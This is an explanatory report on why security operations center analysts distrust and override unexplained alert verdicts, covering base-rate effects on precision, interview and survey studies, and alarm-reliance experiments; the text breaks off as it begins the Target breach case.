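# Why Security Analysts Distrust and Override Opaque Machine-Learning Verdicts

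## Alerts, scores and verdicts in a security operations center

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computers and networks, investigates signs of intrusion and responds to attacks. Some organizations staff their own center, some pay a managed provider that monitors many customers, and some combine the two. Much of the daily work is handling alerts, which are notices from a tool that something may be malicious. Many alerts come from commercial products that give a file, user or computer a risk score, or a verdict such as "malicious," without showing the analyst the reasoning. Analysts often distrust these verdicts, and they close some without investigating, check others by hand and overrule others. This is partly because of the products themselves and partly because attacks are rare, so even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms.

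### From sensor to closed ticket

In November 2021 an attacker broke into a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing center at the University of Illinois. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the episode in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* from the alert logs and incident reports of NCSA's nine-person SOC. The attacker had tried and failed to break into several other machines the day before. At 3:42 a.m. on November 10 the attacker connected to a misconfigured database, and two minutes later downloaded three files onto the server. The server then began scanning outside networks and guessing passwords.

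The sensor in this case was Zeek, an open-source program that watches network traffic. A rule engine at NCSA compares Zeek's logs with conditions the staff have set and raises an alert when they match. The break-in produced 1,101 alerts, of which 1,069 were for web login attempts from the compromised server.

The SIEM (security information and event management system) collects alerts and logs from across the organization and correlates them. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an interview study with 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, describes the steps. Collectors take in logs from firewalls, servers and security products. The SIEM converts them to a common format, and correlation rules then link events that mean little separately. The last step ranks the results. Some practitioners use the word "alarm" only for the correlated result, but the analyst's task is the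 same for alerts and alarms.

Alerts come from endpoint detection software as well as network sensors. This software runs on laptops and servers and monitors files and running programs. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) includes a typical endpoint alert among six real cases from a European SOC. The alert concerned a script in PowerShell, the Windows scripting language, and gave a virus label, the name of the affected file and the account involved. The software had already blocked and quarantined the file, but the analyst still had to judge whether the label was right and whether anything else had happened on that machine.

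That first judgment, called triage, is whether to close the alert, investigate it or pass it to a senior colleague. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labor, in which tier 1 analysts do the triage, tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for attacks that no tool has reported. A tier 1 analyst typically looks up the machine in an asset database, searches the SIEM for related events and records the outcome in a ticket. Experienced analysts write playbooks that set out the steps for each kind of alert. Managed providers rely on playbooks more than in-house teams do, because each customer wants something different.

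At NCSA the analysts cut off traffic to and from the server, opened a ticket, confirmed that a download was malicious, suspended related servers and blocked access to the database service. On December 23, six weeks later, they restored an image of the server for forensics and shut the machine down. A managed provider could not have done most of this. One lead analyst at such a firm told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team monitors and notifies but has no authority to shut down a customer's communications, so its work often ends once it has notified the customer. The team also sees only the logs that the customer agrees to share.

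The 1,101 alerts from the break-in were among 17,839 that NCSA's network monitoring raised that day. An automatic system blocked the sources of about 4,000 failed attack attempts, and more than 7,000 other alerts had legitimate explanations.

### Rules and learned detections

A rule is an explicit condition, written by a person, that fires whenever it is met. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reprints one from the public collection of rules in Sigma, a format that SOCs can translate into the query language of their SIEM. It concerns certutil, a Windows utility for handling certificates that can also convert a file into plain text, which attackers can use to smuggle data out. The rule fires when a newly started program has "-encode" in its command line and either a path ending in "certutil.exe" or the built-in original name "CertUtil.exe". The check on the original name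 catches a copy that an attacker has renamed.

An analyst who receives this alert can compare the rule's conditions with the log record and see which ones were met. The rule's text fully determines whether a given record raises an alert. It also includes a warning that ordinary use of the encoding function will trigger the rule.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reviews an early example of learned detection, published by Warrender and colleagues in 1999. Programs use system calls to request services from the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file. Warrender's team recorded the calls that nine privileged Unix programs made, mostly on production machines, and trained several detection methods on part of the normal traces. They measured false alarms on the rest of the normal traces, and detection by inserting intrusions into normal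 traffic. One method was a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that estimates an internal state from the calls so far and assigns a probability to what comes next. Sequences with a very low probability under the model count as suspicious.

An anomaly detector raises an alert when a probability it computes falls below a cutoff, not when activity meets a condition that someone wrote. That probability depends on all the learned parameters together. Such a detector can catch an attack nobody has seen before, which a signature (a rule that matches a known pattern) generally cannot. But it flags unusual behavior, which is often innocent. Axelsson adds that an attacker may gradually teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Other learned detectors train on labeled examples of both attacks and harmless activity, so they depend on the quality of the labels.

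Many learned detectors produce a continuous risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score becomes an alert or a "malicious" verdict. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also causes the detector to miss more real threats. A verdict therefore reflects a decision about that tradeoff, which the customer makes in some products and the vendor makes in others. The analyst may see neither the score nor the threshold.

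### Two sources of opacity

A detection is opaque when the analyst cannot inspect the logic behind it, because the model is hard to interpret or because the vendor keeps the logic secret. Either cause can occur without the other.

Closed signature products are opaque only because vendors keep their logic secret. The condition may be as simple as the certutil rule, but the customer cannot read it. An incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that such an alert very often comes with a one-sentence description and that the logic behind it is proprietary. The vendor could remove this opacity by publishing the condition, but has a good reason not to, since an attacker who can read a signature can vary the attack to avoid it. Axelsson doubted in 2000, however, that vendors could keep signatures from would-be intruders.

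A hidden Markov model that a SOC trains on its own data has the opposite problem, because the staff can print every parameter and still be unable to explain a verdict in the ticket. Commercial learned products can have both problems. In that case, disclosure alone will not give the analyst a reason for the verdict, and a method for explaining models does little good if the vendor withholds its output. Some learning methods do produce readable models. RIPPER, which Warrender's team tested on the same traces, learns if-then rules that a person can follow.

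When a secret signature triggers an alert, an analyst can search the raw network packets for whatever set it off, unless the traffic is encrypted. A lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that the matched content and a few bytes after it are not enough to confirm that anything bad has happened. An alert from a statistical detector may have no match even in the full packets, because no single piece of the record caused it. Only two of the 20 practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed used machine-learning tools, so the complaints about "black boxes" in their interviews are mostly about closed signature products.

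### False positives and benign triggers

Analysts use "false positive" in two senses. In the strict sense, it is an alert about an event that did not happen or that the tool misclassified. A manager interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues had a customer that sold a piece of furniture listed as a "drop table." Those words are also a database command that attackers try to slip into web forms, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack.

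A benign trigger is an alert that correctly reports the activity it was designed to detect, when that activity is legitimate in the organization. The same manager described signatures for vulnerable versions of Java. They were correct every time, but they produced a very large number of alerts because many companies run old versions of Java.

Yang and colleagues worked through the alert categories with two NCSA analysts and classed at least 49 percent of the alerts from 2020 to 2022 as benign triggers. Penetration tests by outside security firms accounted for 2.7 million of these and logging failures for another 2.5 million. At least 27 percent of all alerts were attack attempts that failed. Nearly a quarter remained unexplained even after this effort, which suggests that sorting alerts takes considerable undocumented local knowledge.

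The distinction matters when judging a tool because it shows what went wrong. An alert about furniture is a fault in the detection, which its author should fix. An alert about a scheduled security scan means that the detection worked but nobody had told the tool about the scan. A buyer who counts both as errors may reject a product that works, while one who counts neither will underestimate the work, since the analyst has to open both kinds of alert. Yang and colleagues see the same problem in training data. A model trained on benign triggers labeled as malicious may produce more of them, while labeling them as harmless groups attack-like patterns with ordinary traffic.

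One analyst's estimate that 99 percent of alerts are false positives gave Alahmadi and colleagues their title, and they attribute most of that figure to benign triggers. Their evidence is interviewees' accounts of their own experience. NCSA's figure of about half is a measured lower bound, but it covers only network alerts at one research center with an unusually open network. Published rates are also hard to compare because researchers define false positives differently. For example, Moosmann and colleagues count a scheduled vulnerability scan as a false positive, while Yang and colleagues count it as a benign trigger.

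### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real attack. It depends on the base rate (the share of all events that are really malicious), the detection rate (the share of malicious events that raise an alert) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless events that raise one). In this formula the false-positive rate covers every alert on harmless activity, benign triggers included:

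precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all events that are attacks and raise an alert. The denominator is the share of all events that raise an alert for any reason.

Suppose an organization records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, a base rate of 0.01 percent. A detector with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent raises 95 true alerts and misses five malicious events. It also raises about 1,000 false alerts on the 999,900 harmless events. Its precision is therefore 95 out of roughly 1,095 alerts, or about 8.7 percent, even though it classifies 99.9 percent of all events correctly.

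| Setting | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example as given | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Detection rate raised to 100% | 100 | about 1,000 | 9.1% |
| False-positive rate cut to 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 48.7% |
| False-positive rate cut to 0.001% | 95 | about 10 | 90.5% |
| Only 10 malicious events a day | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

Catching every attack would barely raise a detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are real attacks. Precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate and on how common attacks are, so the same detector's precision can fall tenfold on a day with fewer attacks.

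In 2000, Axelsson showed how the base-rate fallacy applies to intrusion detection. The fallacy is judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers a small installation with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could raise false alarms on no more than one event in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

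Axelsson compared published test results with this requirement and found that several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The hidden Markov model came close to meeting it, on data from a handful of programs. Axelsson acknowledged that the assumed frequencies were guesses. The claim that operators would stop believing a system if half its alarms were false was also a guess, based on research on power stations and other industrial plants because no one had run the experiment in computer security.

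Measurement has since supported the broad point. Yang and colleagues could connect only about 0.01 percent of NCSA's alerts to true attacks, and Ndichu and colleagues cite that figure as evidence that Axelsson's constraint still applies. However, Yang and colleagues count only successful compromises as true attacks. The share rises above a quarter if failed attempts also count, so any precision figure depends on whether something like a blocked password guess is considered a real attack.

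Precision also doesn't count the attacks that a system misses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests language-model agents on alert triage, therefore reports both the fraction of attack alerts that the system wrongly dismisses and the fraction of all alerts that it sends to a person. Both are needed because a system that dismissed every alert would create no work for analysts but miss every attack.

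### What an analyst can do with a verdict

Suppose a commercial product flags the certutil command as "malicious" on an administrator's laptop and gives no reason. An analyst who closes the alert because this product is usually wrong has dismissed it. Dismissal means closing or ignoring an alert without gathering enough evidence to settle it, and it may be correct by luck. An analyst who pulls the command line and the user's recent activity from the SIEM is re-verifying the verdict, which means checking it against separately gathered evidence. If that evidence shows a routine backup script and the analyst records the event as harmless, that is an override, a decision against the verdict after considering it. An analyst can also override a benign verdict by escalating the event. Over-reliance is accepting a verdict that a reasonable check would have shown to be wrong.

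Dismissal and override describe how an analyst reached a decision, which may be right or wrong, whereas over-reliance occurs only when the tool's verdict was wrong. A count of overrides therefore does not show whether the analysts or the tool were right more often.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished two ways of using automation badly. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) quotes their definitions of misuse as "over-reliance on automation" and disuse as "underutilization of automation." Dzindolet and colleagues define disuse as failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would have brought the better result, and misuse as relying on it when ignoring it would have. By that standard, an analyst who ignores a tool is guilty of disuse if the tool is good, but not if it is bad.

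Their own experiments produced both misuse and disuse in the same task. Participants looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When a computer aid gave its answer first, participants erred 27 percent of the time when the aid was wrong and 13 percent of the time when it was right, so misuse was more likely than disuse. In companion studies, participants saw the aid's answer only after committing to their own. Afterwards they chose whether a small reward would depend on their decisions or the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81 percent chose their own decisions.

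The comparison is between separate studies that used different measures, so it cannot show that timing alone made the difference. It is still relevant to alerts, because an alert shows the analyst the tool's conclusion before the analyst has made a judgment, and participants relied too much on the aid when they saw its conclusion first. But those participants had little experience with the aid, while an analyst in a SOC may have seen months of alerts from the same product.

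## What surveys and interviews say about machine-learning detections

Most of what researchers know about analysts' attitudes comes from interviews and surveys, because SOCs rarely share their internal records. Three academic interview studies, published in 2019, 2022 and 2023, give the most detail, and industry surveys from 2025 and 2026 have larger samples. These sources contain many complaints about false and unexplained alerts, but much less about machine-learning detections in particular. The fullest set of complaints comes from practitioners who hardly used such detections, and the one study devoted to machine learning interviewed only two people with the job title of analyst.

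### The Oxford study

Alahmadi and colleagues at the University of Oxford began with an online questionnaire that 20 SOC practitioners completed. Respondents rated their agreement with ten statements on a five-point scale. Fourteen agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve agreed that most intrusion detection systems, which watch networks or computers for signs of a break-in, produce an overwhelming number of alerts. Eighteen agreed that automated systems cannot detect and initially analyze possible attacks without people.

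The respondents had mixed views of their tools. Six agreed that current intrusion detection systems are inadequate at detecting attacks, and seven disagreed. Nine chose the neutral answer on whether their tools frequently miss attacks, perhaps because analysts seldom learn about an attack that no tool reported.

The near-unanimous agreement about human involvement is weaker evidence than it looks. The statement combined two claims, that a person's involvement matters and that automation cannot manage alone, and the respondents do this work for a living, which may have influenced their answers. They also answered before language-model agents for alert triage existed, so their views are about older tools.

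Alahmadi and colleagues used the questionnaire to choose interview topics and claim no statistical significance for its results. They recruited respondents through senior security staff with whom they had institutional ties, and some organizations reviewed the questions before passing them on. Because the answers were anonymous, the team could not tell how many SOCs the 20 respondents came from or how many were also interviewed.

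The interviews involved 21 people in seven SOCs, five in the UK and one each in Bulgaria and India. Ten were analysts by title, and most of the others were engineers or managers. Few new themes appeared after the 13th interview, so more interviews with similar people would probably have added little. The findings still may not hold for SOCs elsewhere, and the researchers warn against generalizing from them.

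Only two of the 20 questionnaire respondents used machine-learning tools, while 18 used intrusion detection systems and 16 used a SIEM. The interviewers therefore concentrated on the tools people had, and asked about machine learning mainly to find out why so few SOCs had adopted it. Interviewees gave four reasons:

- They doubted the machine learning in commercial products.
- No accreditation body could attest that a model was sound, which was an obstacle to using one on government networks.
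- Organizations lacked the historical data to train a model.
- They expected many false positives.

Alahmadi and colleagues attribute all four reasons to three interviewees. A lead analyst at a managed provider gave the first and last, arguing that people do not do the same things every day, so a model that learns what is normal will raise many false alarms. That is a reasonable objection to anomaly detection, but the analyst gave it as an opinion about such products and did not describe using one. The other two reasons are obstacles to deployment, which an organization could face even if its analysts were eager to try the tool. The study's complaints are mostly about closed signature products, so it provides little evidence about learned detections.

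### Interviews about machine learning

*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 people who had designed, managed or used tools that classify activity as malicious or benign. Fourteen had used or designed machine-learning tools. The team recruited ten participants through the freelance marketplace Upwork, seven through personal contacts and one through Twitter. It did not recruit in the European Economic Area or mainland China, where privacy laws would have complicated the study.

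Participants credited machine learning with finding patterns too complex or subtle for a person to write as a rule. One researcher said that a model of how a user clicks and which pages they often visit could distinguish that user from an attacker who has stolen their password. An analyst said that 20 years of growth in data and alerts had made manual processing untenable. Another researcher estimated that rules handle over 90 percent of detection in industry and machine learning the rest.

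False positives were the fault that made people drop a tool. A manager with 25 years in security said that customers annoyed by a product's false-positive rate immediately replace it. Rules can also produce many false alerts, but participants thought that an author could narrow a rule to its target, whereas a model that has to generalize is harder to restrict. One researcher said that keeping a model's false-positive rate very low sometimes means losing many true detections.

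Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks, even though they thought machine learning might miss fewer. Some said that every tool misses something and that a second tool can cover the gap. A developer said that differences in the miss rate hardly matter because an attacker only has to get in once. This holds for a determined attacker who keeps trying, but an organization that faces many attackers is still better off stopping more of them. Timing probably plays a part as well, since a false alert takes up an analyst's time the same day, while a SOC may not learn of a missed attack for months, if ever.

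The manager who described customers throwing products out also said, "ML for most people is like a check engine light, something is wrong." A verdict alone, the manager said, leaves people to spend time working out what problem they have and what to do about it. Thirteen of the study's 18 participants thought machine-learning tools had poor usability, a category that included setting up a tool and responding to its output.

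The research literature treats opacity as the main obstacle to adoption. Mink and colleagues present their findings as a correction, because most participants still worried about whether the tools classify correctly. However, ten participants named effectiveness as a factor in choosing a tool and ten named usability, so these counts don't show that either concern is more common. The two are also hard to separate, since a false alert takes longer to clear when the tool doesn't explain it.

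Only two of the study's 18 participants were analysts by title, which limits what it can show about analysts. The others were seven managers, three engineers, three researchers, two developers and one penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The manager who compared machine learning to a check engine light also made the remark behind the paper's title, so much of what a reader is likely to remember comes from one person. Another manager, who was familiar only with rule-based tools, wanted a human to press the final button and explained, "I've read enough science fiction stuff that I don't like automated things."

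These informed opinions about what buyers will accept are indirect evidence of what an analyst does with a verdict. Of the two analysts, the one who thought manual processing was untenable called machine learning a good tool for the job.

### The dispute over false positives

For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from six industries. The paper's introduction states that none of the interviewees considered false positives a major issue, whereas academics believe they are fatal to automatic detection.

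The detailed results are less absolute. In them, 15 of the 18 say false positives are not a major issue, and the percentages by role imply that one analyst and two managers reported a high false-positive rate as a problem. That large majority is still hard to reconcile with the 14 of 20 in the Oxford questionnaire.

Alahmadi and colleagues designed their interviews partly to explain this contradiction, and they attribute most reported false positives to benign triggers. This could reconcile the two studies if Kokulu's interviewees counted only real detection errors, while Alahmadi's respondents counted every alert that did not lead to an attack. The two teams' definitions make this explanation harder to accept.

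| | Alahmadi and colleagues | Kokulu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim at issue | False positives are frequent | False positives are a major issue |
| Definition of a false positive | The tool detects an event that did not happen | The tool marks legitimate activity as malicious |
| Answers | 14 of 20 agreed | 15 of 18 said they are not |
| Workplaces | Unknown for the questionnaire; five of the seven SOCs in the interviews were managed providers | 13 people in in-house SOCs, five in outsourced ones |

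The Oxford definition of a false positive excludes benign triggers, while Kokulu's would include many of them. If participants had followed these definitions, the Oxford respondents should have complained less about false positives than Kokulu's interviewees, but they complained more. So benign triggers can explain the disagreement only if participants in at least one study ignored the definition. That is quite possible, since the Oxford interviewees used the term loosely. But neither team asked its participants to separate false positives from benign triggers, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

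Part of the disagreement may come from the claims themselves, since false positives can be frequent without being a major problem if the team has a routine for handling them. All of Kokulu's participants tuned their alerts by hand, correcting false positives as they found them, and one manager said the team had a pretty good cycle for it. Another manager cautioned that tuning out every false positive would mean missing some real attacks.

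The type of SOC may matter more. The Oxford paper lists five interviewees who described alerts from intrusion detection systems as mostly false, each from a different managed provider. None came from the two in-house SOCs, which supplied 11 of the 21 interviewees, though one in-house analyst called false positives the tedious part of the work. An in-house analyst can ask a colleague whether an unusual login was expected, while a managed provider often has to wait for the customer. Most of Kokulu's participants worked in-house, but one analyst in an outsourced SOC said that automation should not be fully trusted because of false positives.

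The evidence for this pattern comes from a few people, and NCSA's in-house SOC is a counterexample, where Yang and colleagues classed 49 percent of the network alerts as benign triggers.

Some of the same frustration may also appear in Kokulu's results under other names. Five participants complained about uncorrelated and irrelevant threat intelligence (information about current attackers and their methods), and five had concerns about reports and logs. Recruitment could also have softened the answers. The team first emailed both strangers and acquaintances, but only acquaintances replied. It then recruited part of the sample by asking managers to refer one of their analysts, and managers may not have picked the unhappiest ones.

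Records that analysts keep as they work would be a better test than either set of interviews. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a Microsoft product in which customers' analysts grade each incident as a true positive, a false positive or a "benign positive," the paper's term for a benign trigger. Microsoft published a dataset of one million incidents with these grades, which researchers can use to count how often analysts in many organizations blame the tool and how often they blame the circumstances. The grades are imperfect evidence because an incident can combine several alerts with different grades, in which case the Microsoft team uses the majority grade and counts ties as true positives.

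### Surveys and polls since 2025

The longest-running industry survey comes from the SANS Institute, a security training company. In its 2019 edition, cited by Alahmadi and colleagues, practitioners were dissatisfied with AI and machine-learning tools because of frequent false positives and the amount of skilled work the tools required. In *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), two of the three AI and machine-learning technologies ranked at the very bottom for satisfaction. Generative language tools scored 2 out of 4. Endpoint detection and its extended versions, which combine data from laptops, servers, email and other sources, were the only technology to score above 3.

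Crowley attributes the low scores to management. The tools are new, and organizations often introduce them without a clear owner, enough budget or a plan for fitting them into daily work. In the same survey, 42 percent of SOCs used AI tools without customizing them. Crowley also expects the scores to improve, noting that device-discovery tools ranked last in 2017 and now rank in the middle. These findings don't show whether analysts believe a particular verdict, because a practitioner might give a low score to an accurate tool that is cut off from the rest of the SOC's systems.

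The survey's categories also make it hard to compare learned detections with rules. Generative tools mostly write and summarize text, so a low score for them is weak evidence about detection. The best-rated category, endpoint detection, may include a good deal of machine learning. Freitas and Gharib define a detector in Microsoft's extended detection and response product as "a security rule or ML model that generates alerts." An analyst satisfied with that product may already rely on learned detections without thinking of them as AI. If so, the SANS scores measure opinions of products sold as AI more than opinions of machine learning.

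*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) had 444 respondents, about 150 of whom answered the part on satisfaction. Endpoint detection again came first for satisfaction, but the report gives no separate score for AI tools, so it can't show whether their low 2025 ratings have changed. Seventy-nine percent of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 percent had made them part of a defined workflow. The 79 percent isn't directly comparable with the Oxford questionnaire, in which two of 20 respondents used such tools, because "AI" in the 2026 survey includes chat assistants that an analyst can open in a browser.

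Crowley's worry has also changed. The 2026 report describes the biggest AI risk in a SOC as an analyst who trusts a bad tool, more than the tool itself. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study about language models in SOCs, describes a similar shift in practitioners' concerns, from false alarms to attacks that the tool misses.

The SANS figures need some caution. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, sponsored the 2025 survey, and the sponsors in 2026 included the security company Horizon3.ai. SANS sells courses, and both reports conclude that SOCs need more skilled people. The 2026 report is also inconsistent about one pair of satisfaction scores, 2.76 and 2.14 out of 4. It attributes the higher score to SOCs with skilled practitioners in one place and to SOCs that send all their data to the SIEM in another.

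Vendors' own polls are more favorable to AI. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. Forty percent ran AI in their SOC, another 56 percent were evaluating or piloting it, and 4 percent had ruled it out. Of those running it, 72 percent said it had cut the time they spend investigating alerts by at least a quarter. But 46 percent of the teams that had built their own AI tools had since scrapped or replaced them, a finding that favors Prophet Security because it sells an alternative to in-house tools.

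The time savings do not show that the verdicts deserved trust. An analyst can finish sooner because the tool has gathered the right evidence, or because the analyst has stopped checking. Freitas and Gharib report that customers rated 89 percent of interactions with Microsoft's recommendations positively, but this figure includes only customers who left feedback, and they could have rated an incorrect recommendation positively.

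Academic surveys from 2026 have found more reluctance, though in the related field of threat intelligence. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) combines interviews with a survey of practitioners in finance. Half of the respondents called trust in AI-generated recommendations a major challenge, and another 28.6 percent called it a significant one. Threat intelligence mostly covers what attackers are doing in general, so these answers may not apply to an analyst judging a single alert.

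Better surveys are difficult to run because analysts are busy and their employers guard information about their defenses. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) sent SOC professionals a questionnaire about AI adoption and received six responses, two of them from analysts. They then had six language models answer as if they were those six people, to see whether simulated respondents could make up for small samples. The models' answers were consistent, but they differed systematically from the real experts' answers and clustered around the middle of the scale. The models also disagreed with one another less than people do. The researchers concluded that simulated answers can help test a questionnaire but cannot replace practitioners.

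## How alerts without a stated reason come to be dismissed

An alert from a closed product may give the analyst little more than a name, a severity level and the address of a computer. Without knowing what triggered the alert, the analyst can't tell which log entry or file would confirm it or rule it out, and has to search broadly. That takes a long time and often settles nothing. After enough of these searches, analysts think less of that type of alert, and they close later ones quickly or never open them. Interviews support the early steps of this sequence fairly well. There is less evidence that a low opinion of alerts leads to habitual dismissal, and the best evidence comes from experiments outside security.

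### From a missing reason to no action

Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, three of whom named the closed logic of intrusion detection systems as a weakness. All three worked for managed providers. When the product's short description doesn't explain the detection, the analyst has to work from whatever else the product shows, such as the name of the filter that fired, and research what that filter might detect.

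Analysts next turn to the raw network traffic. One of the three, a lead analyst, said that without it "you're pretty blind." A manager at another provider said that if the traffic is encrypted, an analyst might get the alert but cannot see the raw text. Records from the computer involved could still show whether the alert is real, if the customer shares them.

According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the lead analyst also explained that vague alerts leave analysts unsure whether there is an attack, and that because of this uncertainty they take no action. The researchers quote the lead analyst only on the difficulty of confirming an attack, so the link to inaction depends on their summary of one interview. That link is plausible, since an analyst who can't confirm an attack has little to report. But uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. An engineer at a third provider said that most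 analysts are afraid not to raise an alert with the customer, so they pass on a great many.

An incident responder said of intrusion detection products whose makers will not disclose why an alert fires, "I can't have really high respect on that." Other interviewees called such alerts "untrustworthy" and "poor." The responder's judgment covers a whole class of products, so it applies to each new alert before anyone has looked at it. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that unexplained alerts desensitize analysts. However, the responder was describing an attitude, and the study did not track how many alerts analysts closed or how long they spent on them.

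### Frequent false alarms

Analysts could also lose respect for a tool that explains its alerts well but is usually wrong. Practitioners call the effect of too many alerts that lead nowhere "alert fatigue." Ndichu and colleagues define it as at least one of three measures exceeding what the SOC can tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming the queue by severity and relying too heavily on the tool's severity scores. For the fall in accuracy, Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' impressions and practitioner reports, because measurements from working SOCs are scarce.

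Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect of false alarms in a laboratory. They analyzed results from 51 of 52 volunteers recruited through computing mailing lists, security courses and the IT security office at a US university. Each participant played a junior analyst and either dismissed or escalated to a senior analyst each of 50 alerts about "impossible travel," in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. One group saw 25 real alerts and 25 false ones, while the other saw seven real and 43 false.

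Each alert listed the cities, the number of logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had disguised their location with a virtual private network. A playbook explained how to weigh these details. The experiment therefore shows how frequent false alarms affect analysts who can see the reasons for each alert.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 25 | 26 |
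| Real alerts escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Correct decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The group with more false alarms took about 40 percent longer, and a much smaller share of the alerts it escalated were real. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in detecting real alerts was not.

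The difference in base rates explains most of the gap in precision. Someone who escalates 80 percent of real alerts and 20 percent of false ones will have a precision of 80 percent in the first group and 39 percent in the second, without behaving any differently. The two groups also made nearly the same share of correct decisions overall. Participants in the 86 percent group did work more slowly, spending an average of 21.4 seconds on each alert, compared with 15.6 seconds in the other group. This is clearer evidence that false alarms changed how people worked, and it is the opposite of hasty dismissal. One participant in the 86 percent group reported escalating many more alerts than seemed warranted, to avoid missing a threat.

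The experiment lasted about an hour and gave participants no feedback on their decisions, so it could not reproduce months of working with a tool that is usually wrong. Its false-alarm rate may also have been too low to harm detection. Layman and Roden point to an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which detection suffered only when 99 percent of alarms were false. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a newer trial in which 167 security analysts each worked through a queue of 25 emails. The researchers planted wrong verdicts from an AI agent to measure trust and diligence. They did not vary the number of alerts, so the trial provides little evidence about fatigue.

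### Alarms that nobody can check

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin separated the two causes more directly, though with students and a simulated chemical plant. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 participants. An alarm system marked containers of a chemical as good or faulty, and participants decided whether to send each container for rework while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. In every group, the detector caught 80 percent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. Manzey and colleagues varied only how common faulty containers were, so between 10 and 90 percent of the alarms were correct, depending on the group.

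In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 people in the groups where half the alarms or fewer were correct, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of the alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Ignoring alarms was often sensible, since right and wrong decisions carried equal rewards and penalties, and it left more time for the arithmetic.

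The second experiment let participants open an image of the container that always showed whether the alarm was right. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the supply orders. In the two groups with the least accurate alarms, nobody ignored 90 percent of the alarms. Most people checked nearly every alarm, even when nine out of ten were false, which left them less time for the supply orders. In the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were correct, participants placed an average of about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

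These were separate experiments, and the second offered a larger maximum bonus, so the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. But the change in behavior was large and held in the third experiment, where a check took about 14 seconds. Only three of that experiment's 60 participants ignored more than 80 percent of the alarms. In the fourth experiment, an extra task did affect the results, so workload matters as well.

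The alarms came without reasons in all four experiments, yet participants stopped ignoring them once they could use other information to settle whether an alarm was real. This suggests that a missing reason leads to dismissal mainly by making an alert hard to check. An unexplained alert on encrypted traffic is close to the first experiment, while an alert from a readable rule, shown with the matching log record, is closer to the second. Many SOC alerts fall between the two, because an analyst can investigate them at length and still not know whether they are real. The experiments did not include such inconclusive checks.

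### The Target breach

The best-known case of an alert that prompted no action comes from the 2013 theft of customer data at the US retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek (2014) reconstructed it from interviews with more than ten former Target employees and eight other people with knowledge of the attack. Target had bought a $1.6 million malware detection system from the security company FireEye and was still rolling it out.

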